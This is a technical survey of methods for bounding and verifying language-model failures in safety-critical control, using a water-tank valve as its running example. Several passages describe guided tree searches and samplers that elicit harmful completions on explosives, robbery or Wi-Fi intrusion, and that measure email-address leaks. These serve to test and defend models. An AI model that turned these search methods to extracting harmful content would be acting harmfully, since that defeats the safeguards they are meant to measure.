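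Computing is now cheap and a language model can run on thousands of processors at once, but testing is also limited by the supply of real inputs. Without its float switch, the valve controller is allowed at most one dangerous output in 526 million, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 2.8 billion clean samples. The computing might be affordable, but at one reading a minute the plant would need 5,300 years to supply that many readings. Running the model repeatedly on last year's log would not replace them, because the log lacks the rare situations that a longer record would contain.

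Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs and inspections can justify more confidence than testing alone, but doubted that such evidence could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The most practical response is to require less reliability from the model. With the float switch fitted, one dangerous output in a million is tolerable, and 5.3 million readings is about ten years of operation at one plant, or one year at ten similar plants. This assumes that the switch and the model fail independently, which is more plausible for a mechanical switch than for a second language model.

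### Adding up the bad branches

Sampling is wasteful when bad outputs are rare, because nearly every run produces another good one. In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues described a way to search for bad outputs. They treat all possible outputs to a prompt as a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds one token, and each leaf is a complete output.

Suppose a search finds three bad leaves with probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.00002. The model can produce only one output per run, so $p$ is at least their sum, 0.00052. Further searching can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson limits, the bound has no confidence level, because it is a sum of the model's own probabilities.

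The tree is far too large to explore in full, so the search needs guidance towards bad leaves. Nazeri and colleagues collect an unrestricted model's responses to the prompt, 64 harmful and 64 harmless. They record the tested model's internal activations on each response and subtract the average for the harmless responses from the average for the harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with harm. The program scores each partial output by multiplying its probability by how closely its activations match that direction. It extends the highest-scoring partial output with each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens, and repeats. Poor guidance makes the search less productive, but the lower bound remains valid.

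The table compares this search with ordinary sampling. Both methods use temperature 1.0 and generate 1,000 tokens. The limits from sampling hold with 95 percent confidence.

| Model and subject of the request | Lower bound from the search | Lower limit from samples | Upper limit from samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4, explosives | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 5.2% |
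| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.4% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, breaking into Wi-Fi | $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.6% | 16% |

In the first two cases, sampling found no bad outputs, but the search proved that they are possible. In the last two, bad outputs were common enough to appear in a few dozen samples, and sampling gave a lower bound on their probability millions of times higher than the search did. The search is therefore most useful when sampling finds no bad outputs.

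A lower bound on the probability of a bad output can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If an operator tolerates at most one bad output in a million, a model with a lower bound of two in a million fails. Phi-4's lower bound of $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ doesn't show whether it passes, because the true probability could be that low or it could be 20 percent. The bound may be small only because the search looked in the wrong places.

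The lower bound can be false if the judge flags harmless outputs, but missing bad outputs only makes it smaller than it could be. The judge in most of these experiments was a list of words, and it flagged some Wi-Fi responses that warned that hacking is illegal and then named a common networking package. However, the search lists the outputs it counted, so a person can read them and remove the false alarms.

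### Bounds from both sides

To show that a prompt is safe, a verifier has to account for the outputs it has not examined. In BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues do this by keeping track of the whole tree. At every moment, the probabilities of the outputs judged good, the outputs judged bad and the unexplored branches add up to 1. If $B$ is the total for bad outputs and $U$ the total for unexplored branches, then

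$$B \le p \le B + U.$$

The program always explores the most probable unexplored branch next. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to deal with every branch above a chosen probability.

One test compared BEAVER with the one-sided search by Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts meant to provoke toxic text from Qwen3-4B. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a bad output was above 10 percent. BEAVER showed that 8 prompts were risky and 22 were not, and left 20 undecided. With a similar amount of computing, the one-sided search showed that 6 were risky but could not show that any prompt was not risky.

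A 10 percent threshold is far too lenient for a valve, and much lower ones can be verified only for very short outputs. On prompts meant to elicit insecure code, with outputs of at most 32 tokens, BEAVER used an average of 6,125 runs per prompt and still left 15 percent of the probability unexplored. A threshold of one in a million requires $U$ to be below a millionth. When the output was a single email address, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt and left at most 4.3 percent unexplored on average. It also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies that sell online access to a model may not provide.

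### Populations defined by a program

A bound for one prompt is of little use to an operator whose prompts keep changing. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for describing a population of prompts. A Lumos program stores the parts of possible situations as a graph, with links between parts that belong together. Each run picks linked parts at random, builds a prompt from them, sends it to the model and has a judge label the answer. After a fixed number of runs, the program computes a Clopper–Pearson interval or a similar bound on the probability of a bad output.

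The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Every run must therefore start from the same state, and the judge must not retain information from earlier runs or change during the test. Lumos builds on three certifiers that researchers had written separately for particular properties, which Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote as short Lumos programs. One compares a model's responses to prompts that differ only in a person's gender, another draws questions from a medical knowledge graph, and the third tests whether a model stays safe over a multi-turn conversation.

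They also wrote new tests for models that answer questions about images from a simulated car. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the share of correct answers, based on 200 scenes per test.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
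| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

In the test of right turns in the rain, the turn was clear in every scene, so Qwen2-VL's mistake was to advise against a safe turn. This is more a nuisance than a hazard, although Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result as a critical safety failure. Llava's mistakes about stopping are more worrying, because in at least one scene it reported a clear road when there was a barrier ahead. But that test also counts needless stops as errors, so even a statistically sound interval for the error rate doesn't measure how often a model would hit something.

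Another test ran BEAVER inside Lumos programs to measure leaks of private email addresses, so the result covered random prompts and every possible output for each. At temperature 1, with no restriction on which tokens could be sampled, Qwen3-4B leaked an address with a probability of at least 24 percent, averaged over ten populations of prompts. When the researchers instead sampled one output per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for the leak probability was only 1 to 6 percent.

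The prompts in use may also differ from those that the program generates. If no prompt is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the program, the failure rate in use is at most $r$ times the certified rate. Suppose a program draws tank levels evenly from 0 to 100, and the certified failure rate is 0.1 percent. If some levels are up to ten times as common in the real tank as in the program, the failure rate in use is guaranteed only to be at most 1 percent. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that the program never generates, such as one containing a garbled sensor reading.

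### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When a bound would need billions of samples, researchers can still try to estimate the probability of a bad output. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on small models with one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew random inputs and always took the most probable next token, so the inputs were the only source of randomness. They counted an output as bad if it was one chosen token, so no judge could misclassify it.

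The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$ that makes the bad output more common, and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{bad}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[x \text{ gives a bad output}]\right].$$

Suppose one in a million ordinary inputs gives a bad output, and $Q$ makes each of these bad inputs 10,000 times as common. About 10 in 1,000 samples from $Q$ then give a bad output, and each bad output is weighted by 1/10,000. The estimate is $10/(1{,}000 \times 10{,}000)$, or one in a million.

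The second approach, activation extrapolation, can give an estimate even if no sample produces a bad output. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined parts from different inputs. From 65,536 runs, they produced about 4.3 billion artificial records. They estimated the probability of the chosen token as the share of these records that would lead to it. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

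Wu and Hilton tried to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But many of the raw estimates were zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an operator who needs an estimate would not have.

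*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the outputs for a single prompt. The method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model, $Q$, and reweights the samples to match the original. The estimates are correct on average, but a particular estimate can be far too low if $Q$ favours one kind of failure and rarely produces another. This problem may not be visible in the samples.

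*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful output when a model receives many more prompts than the test included. The researchers measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output for each test prompt. They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor. If the highest probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-5}$ among 1,000, the trend predicts about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ among 10,000 and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ among 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

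Small probabilities of harm add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous substances, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 percent were too low. In most of these tests, only one exact sentence counted as the harmful output. Its probability is quick to compute, but a model that gave the same information in other words would seem safer than it is.

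These forecasts are not guarantees, because the trend may not continue beyond the data. For example, the valve controller wrongly outputs "open" at a reading of 93.1 but is right at every other reading. A test on 100 other readings would find low probabilities of error, and no trend fitted to them would predict the certain error at 93.1. The method also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which makes this assumption especially doubtful for intrusion detection.

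### Limiting off-topic outputs for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a limit that holds for every possible prompt, including prompts written by an attacker. They pair a large model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The large model proposes a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$. A program accepts the response only if

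$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the system declines to answer.

On each try, the system can return $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Over $T$ tries, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most

$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear in this expression because the guide does not take it as input, so changing the prompt cannot raise the limit for a particular response.

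Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and the guide gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of $2^{-10}$. The probability of a 20-token response is then at most $2^{100-200}$, or about $10^{-30}$, and that of a single-token response is at most $2^{5-10}$, or about 3 percent. These limits make long off-topic answers practically impossible, but not one-word answers.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide of 184 million parameters. They used questions and answers on other subjects as off-topic text. When they limited the probability of each off-topic example to $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15 percent of the good medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent, and a limit of $10^{-10}$ reduced it to 47.7 percent.

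The limit applies to each response separately, not to off-topic responses as a whole. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. This limit keeps any one response within that tolerance, but a list of 1,000 such responses could together appear up to 315 times a year. Any list also leaves out most possible off-topic responses. Each of those still has its own limit, but it may be higher than $10^{-9}$.

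Errors in the guide loosen the limit but don't make it false. If the guide gives a harmful response a high probability, the limit for that response is also high. The guide also assigns these probabilities without taking the question as input. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant for which "Once a year" is a good answer about tax reports. The guide would also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower.

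Domain certification could keep a model from discussing an unrelated topic such as tax, but it could not stop the model from giving the wrong one of two permitted answers. This is a serious weakness for safety-critical uses, where the most dangerous outputs are usually on topic. For example, "open" and "close" are both ordinary commands for a valve, and a report that calls a genetic variant benign uses nearly the same words as one that calls it pathogenic.

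## Model checking: exploring what a model can lead to

Whether "open" is a dangerous command depends on how full the tank is and on what happens next. Model checking takes both into account. An engineer describes a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and a program called a model checker works out what can follow from each state. The "model" in the name is this description of the whole system, which may include a language model.

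### A tank with three states

Suppose the tank is always in one of three states: normal, high or overflowing. Each minute, a normal level rises to high with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays normal. A high level returns to normal with probability 0.95 and overflows with probability 0.05. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

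Let $n_k$ and $h_k$ be the probabilities of an overflow within $k$ steps, starting from normal and from high. Both are zero for $k = 0$, and

$$n_k = 0.9\,n_{k-1} + 0.1\,h_{k-1}, \qquad h_k = 0.05 + 0.95\,n_{k-1}.$$

| Steps | Overflow probability from normal | From high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0095 | 0.0548 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0590 |

Starting from the normal state, the probability of an overflow within four steps is about 1.4 percent. A model checker computes this figure from the model's transition probabilities, with a small numerical error, whereas a simulation would estimate it from sampled runs and need a confidence bound.

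The chain contains no decisions, because the controller's answers are built into its probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions, each with its own probabilities. Suppose the chain's probabilities for a high level apply when the controller answers "closed", while "open" leads to an overflow with probability 0.8 and a return to normal with probability 0.2. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and fixing the policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Always answering "closed" gives the 1.4 percent, always answering "open" gives 22 percent, and every other policy gives a figure between the two. A language model that answers "open" one time in a hundred when the level is high gives 1.6 percent.

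Engineers write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The formula

$$P_{\le 0.02}\big(F^{\le 4}\, \text{overflow}\big)$$

states that the probability of eventually ($F$) reaching an overflow, within four steps, is at most 2 percent. The tank meets this requirement but would fail one with a limit of 1 percent. Without a time limit, the probability of an overflow is 1, because a high level keeps recurring. The average wait is 220 minutes. Another operator, "until" ($U$), can require progress as well as safety: $P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\text{overflow}\; U\; \text{shutdown})$ states that, with probability at least 0.99, the plant reaches a planned shutdown and does not overflow before then.

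### A language model as the policy

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use a language model as the policy. Their tool takes an MDP of the environment and a PCTL requirement as input, and builds the Markov chain as follows.

1. It writes the starting state into a fixed prompt, for example a taxi's position and remaining fuel.
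2. It runs the language model and reads the answer as an action. If the answer contains no valid action, it can use a default.
3. It looks up which states can follow that action and adds them to the chain.
4. It repeats this for every new state until none is left, and passes the chain to Storm, an open-source model checker.

The tool builds only the states that the language model's choices can lead to. The researchers tested five small models on three tasks. A taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, a trader had to avoid bankruptcy, and a walker had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The ice was slippery, so the walker went in the chosen direction only a third of the time. The table gives the probability of failure, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the environment) for comparison.

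| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's zero on the frozen lake, apparently the best result in the table, came from a chain that could not reach the goal. The chain had only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. A walker that always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top edge would produce the same four states and ten transitions. Under an "until" requirement, to reach the goal without falling in first, Mistral's probability of success would have been zero.

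These results depend on the MDP describing the environment correctly and on the model giving repeatable answers. The researchers fixed the random seed so that each prompt always produced the same answer, and the results may not hold for the same model with another seed. With access to token probabilities, the tool could include every possible answer, as in the calculation of the tank's 1.6 percent, but the software that ran the models did not provide those probabilities. The prompt also contained only the present state. If it contained the last ten readings, the MDP would need a separate state for every combination of ten readings.

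### Checking the text generator

The tree of possible outputs to a prompt is a Markov chain in which each new token is a transition. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb build only the probable part of this tree. At each step, they keep the most probable next tokens until these cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80 percent, or reach a maximum number, such as 15. They assign the probability of all other tokens to a single end state.

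They gave several models the prompt "The player won because" and checked the next five tokens for gendered language. Mistral-7B had a 3.65 percent probability of producing male terms and a 0.30 percent probability of producing female terms. Test accuracy could not have revealed this imbalance, because the prompt has no correct continuation. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms considerably more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

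The computed probabilities are lower bounds. If the retained tokens cover exactly 80 percent at each step, five steps retain only $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, of the probability, and the outputs left out could contain anything. Keeping more tokens takes a lot of computation. Even with these limits, the check of male terms for Mistral-7B involved 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours.

Spieker and colleagues also leave out improbable branches in their study of manufacturing plans, but report an interval that accounts for the missing probability, much as BEAVER does. They checked versions of the planning model trained on different shares of the 7,840 possible parts. They counted a part as covered if they could prove that the probability of a correctly ordered plan was at least 90 percent.

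| Share of parts used in training | Test accuracy | Test parts covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 47.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last three versions had test accuracies too similar to tell them apart, but they differed greatly in how much could be proved about their sampled plans. In the versions trained on at least 10 percent of the parts, every complete plan that the researchers explored was correctly ordered, so low coverage reflected branches they had left out, not plans found to be out of order. Coverage also depended on the sampling settings. For the versions trained on 30 and 70 percent of the parts, it stayed at 97 percent or higher up to temperature 1.0 and dropped sharply at 1.3.

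When a rule can be broken, the method finds the most probable violation. For the version with 1 percent training, this was a plan that began with grinding, a finishing operation, before any other operation had shaped the part. The plan had a probability of 0.35 percent, and a model that always chose the most probable token would never have produced it.

The researchers applied the same method to a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. They gave it 200 short prompts and checked the results with a chemistry program. For 110 of the prompts, they found no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 24.8 percent and valid molecules 8.4 percent. About two thirds of the probability of finishing therefore went to chemically impossible molecules.

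### Checking the product

If a language model writes a plan or program that stays fixed afterwards, engineers can check the plan or program before use instead of analysing the model. The check doesn't depend on how the model wrote it.

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, had GPT-4o-mini write short robot programs. Their software converts each program into an automaton, a diagram of its steps and the conditions for moving between them. A model checker then combines the automaton with every possible sequence of observations. One rule was

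$$G(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{drive}),$$

which means that always ($G$), if the robot sees a pedestrian, it does not drive in the next step ($X$). This logic has no probabilities, so a single sequence that breaks the rule is enough to reject the program.

One program for turning right stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The checker found that another pedestrian could arrive during the stop. A second robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. The checker found that someone could take the backpack and answer "no", and the robot would then ask the next person for help even though the backpack was gone. Ordinary trials could easily miss either case.

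Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 programs that had passed the check. Afterwards, nearly all of its programs for driving tasks met the rules.

To avoid checking long plans, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that a sequence of verified plans is also safe if the step from one plan to the next never breaks a rule. Without this condition, one plan could end just as a pedestrian appears and the next could begin by driving. The condition is sufficient for rules about consecutive steps, like this one, but the theorem is stated for all safety rules and is false for some of them. Suppose a valve may open at most once, and two plans each open it once in the middle. Both plans obey the rule and the step between them is harmless, but together they open the valve twice.

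The product can also be a small neural network. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave a language model a description of the environment and had it write every weight of a controller directly, with no training. This is possible because a few neurons can encode a simple rule. For a tank level $x$ in whole percentage points,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 89) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 90)$$

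is 0 up to 89 and 1 from 90 upwards, which is the valve's rule for closing. Storm then checks the finished network, which is fast and always gives the same answer to the same input.

Two language models wrote controllers for three simulated environments, and all 18 controllers achieved the best probability that any policy could. In six further runs, the controller had to meet an "until" requirement about keeping a fuel reserve, and all six final controllers met it. In one of these runs, the language model revised the weights to match a list of optimal actions, which raised the network's accuracy on that list to 98.4 percent but broke the fuel requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the controller met the requirement.

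Engineers often check ordinary program code with bounded model checking, which looks for errors in every possible run up to a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, the language model can revise the code and try again. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as a Markov chain with four stages, from writing the code to completing the proof. If each attempt completes its stage with probability $\delta$, the average total number of attempts is $4/\delta$, or eight when $\delta$ is one half.

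More than 90,000 simulated runs agreed with this formula. But the simulations drew their waiting times from the distribution that the formula assumes, so they could not show whether real language models behave this way. If a model cannot fix a particular error, $\delta$ is zero at that stage and the loop never ends.

### Replacing the transformer

When inputs can have any length, no algorithm can decide every property of every transformer. Some researchers therefore look for a simpler object that behaves like a transformer and is easier to check.

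Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, a finite set of states with a number attached to each move between states. To score a text, a program multiplies the numbers along each path that spells it out, then adds the results. To build the automaton, the researchers run a one-layer transformer on every text up to a chosen length and record its outputs in a table with a row for each possible beginning and a column for each possible ending. They then derive the automaton from a compressed version of the table.

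The table this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings it covers. With the 227-token vocabulary of Sharma's intrusion detector, beginnings and endings of up to two tokens need about 2.7 billion entries, and three tokens need about 140 trillion. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer. The transformer they define has no information about word order, so it would treat "open, close, wait" and "close, open, wait" as identical, although the valve ends up closed after the first and open after the second.

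In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use readable programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting. One such program can check that every "open" has a matching later "close". It counts both commands as it reads, and accepts if the closes never outnumber the opens and the final counts are equal. The researchers translate these programs into a form an existing model checker can handle, so a proof can cover texts of every length.

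They also built a tool that searches for a C-RASP program and uses the model checker to correct its mistakes. Given a reference program, it found a provably equivalent one within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 test languages. When it had to match labelled examples and obey a partial specification, it succeeded for 11.

C-RASP cannot express some simple properties, such as whether a text contains an even number of "open" commands. It also cannot determine whether the last command other than "wait" was "open" when the number of waits is unlimited, so it cannot always keep track of the valve's position. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP captures exactly what transformers can learn on short texts and apply correctly to longer ones. If so, transformers would share this weakness. But the tool learns its programs from examples, not from a trained transformer, so a proof about such a program does not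 apply to a language model already in use.

### Large plants and wrong probabilities

The number of states multiplies with each part of a plant, a problem known as state explosion. Three tanks with 1,001 possible readings each and ten valves that are either open or closed have about a trillion combinations. Building only the reachable states helps, and Gross and colleagues needed only 6 to 11 of them for the taxi. But each state requires a run of the language model. On the frozen lake, DeepSeek-R1 took about 15 minutes per state, and at that rate a million states would take 28 years. Using a small network like those in Gross's study removes most of this computing time.

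Engineers can also group readings into bands, such as "normal" and "high". This is safe only if the controller gives the same answer throughout a band, or if the description allows for every answer it might give. Showing that the answer never changes within a band may require a proof of local robustness.

A more serious objection is that the description may not match the plant. The tank's 1.4 percent depends on a 5 percent chance of overflow from high, but an engineer might know only that this chance is between 2 and 10 percent. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such ranges in an interval MDP. The probability of an overflow within four steps is then between 0.6 and 2.8 percent, so the engineer can no longer prove that the tank meets its 2 percent limit.

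Ranges do not help if a state is missing. To cover a sensor that sticks at 60 while the tank fills, the description must distinguish the true level from the reading. Storm supports this with partially observable MDPs, in which the controller sees only part of the state, but somebody still has to think of the fault. Yang and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities by allowing any observation to follow any other, so their method may reject programs that would be safe in practice. But their rule refers to what the detection software reports, so a robot that drives towards a pedestrian its camera has missed does not violate it.

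## Checking each action before it takes effect

A model checker has to run the language model in every state it considers, whereas a runtime gate checks only the action the model has just proposed. As with the tank's float switch, engineers can therefore verify the gate and a simple backup that takes over when the gate blocks an action, without verifying the model itself.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not need a mathematical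 model of the pilot. For the same reason, a gate that checks a language model's actions does not become harder to verify when the language model grows, and engineers need not verify the gate again when they replace the language model.

### A backup that can take over

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty.

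The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. If $d$ is the distance to the wall and $a$ is the strongest braking, the car is safe only at speeds up to

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}.$$

A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 25 metres if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe "recoverable". A common rule is to switch to the baseline controller slightly before the system reaches the edge of this set, with a margin for how far the state could move in one time step.

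For the tank, the baseline controller closes the inlet. An open inlet raises the level by eight percentage points a minute, so a module that decides once a minute can allow "open" only when the level is at or below 92 percent. If the valve takes 15 seconds to close, the level can rise by up to two more points, and the limit drops to 90. The module also has to monitor the level between commands, because a failed call to the model can leave the inlet open with no new command to check.

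An engineer can work out the recoverable states in advance or have the module simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. Simulation suits complicated plants better, but Hobbs and colleagues note that its predictions may become less accurate further into the future. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the baseline controller with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

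### Shields that plan ahead

A shield is a gate that a program computes from a safety specification and a simplified description of the system being controlled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

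The program treats this as a game in which the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve setting. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield forbids any action that could lead out of those states. The shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the simplified description counts anything above 99 as unsafe. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low, so a shielded controller cannot meet the specification by leaving the tank empty.

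Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the controller, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice. For a language model that answers in one word, the first arrangement could mean removing "open" from the permitted tokens. The second works with any model, even one available only through a company's online service.

In both arrangements, the shield interferes only when an action could lead to a violation under the simplified description. But if the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres may overflow the tank. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the whole procedure for small simulated worlds. Its software generates the description from the simulation, but an engineer has to write the description for a real plant.

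### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A control barrier function filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. An engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. In the form given by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter outputs

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

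Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command the model proposed and $U$ is the set of commands the equipment can carry out. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B(x)u$ describes how it changes in response to the command, so the left side of the condition is the rate at which $h$ changes. The filter lets $h$ fall, but limits the rate more tightly as $h$ approaches zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strict this limit is.

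Suppose a pump can fill or drain the tank by up to 8 percentage points a minute. If $x$ is the level and $u$ the pumping rate, then $h(x) = 100 - x$ and the condition becomes

$$u \le \alpha(100 - x).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per minute, the filter leaves a request to fill at 8 percentage points a minute unchanged until the level reaches 84 percent. It cuts the rate to 5 points a minute at 90 percent and to 1 at 98 percent. The level approaches 100 percent but never exceeds it.

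This proof assumes that the filter updates continuously. With $\alpha = 2$ and one update a minute, the filter would let the level rise from 98 at 4 points a minute, and the tank would overflow before the next update.

It also assumes that $f$ and $B$ are right. Suppose a leaking supply pipe adds one point a minute that $f$ does not include. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the level would settle at 102, where the filter drains the tank as fast as the leak fills it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger version of the safe set. An engineer who expects a leak of this size can set the filter's limit to 98.

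Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If the tank had an inlet valve instead of the pump, and the filter knew about the leak, even closing the valve would not be enough above 98 percent. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for such conflicts between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, so engineers can find the conflicts before the plant runs. A filter can also leave a system safe but stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters create endless cycles and unwanted resting points, such as when a robot halts in front of an obstacle that is directly between it and its goal.

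*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a filter needs the action, the state and the constraints in a form it can evaluate. For example, it can evaluate a pumping rate but not the instruction "fill the tank gently".

### A reachability filter for robots

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state a system could reach, given some uncertainty. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) used it to check GPT-4o's plans for steering a simulated wheeled robot and a small real vehicle towards a target.

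1. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance sensor readings and its goal, and proposes a speed and turning rate for each of the next three steps, or five for the vehicle.
2. A program computes a region for each step that contains every position the robot could reach. It derives these regions from 600 steps of recorded driving instead of from equations of motion.
3. If a region overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan until the overlap disappears.
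4. If it cannot do so in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends with the robot standing still.

The safety proof works step by step. The robot starts in a safe place, where it can stay. At each later step, it either follows a new plan that passed the check or continues with the old one, so it always has a safe plan.

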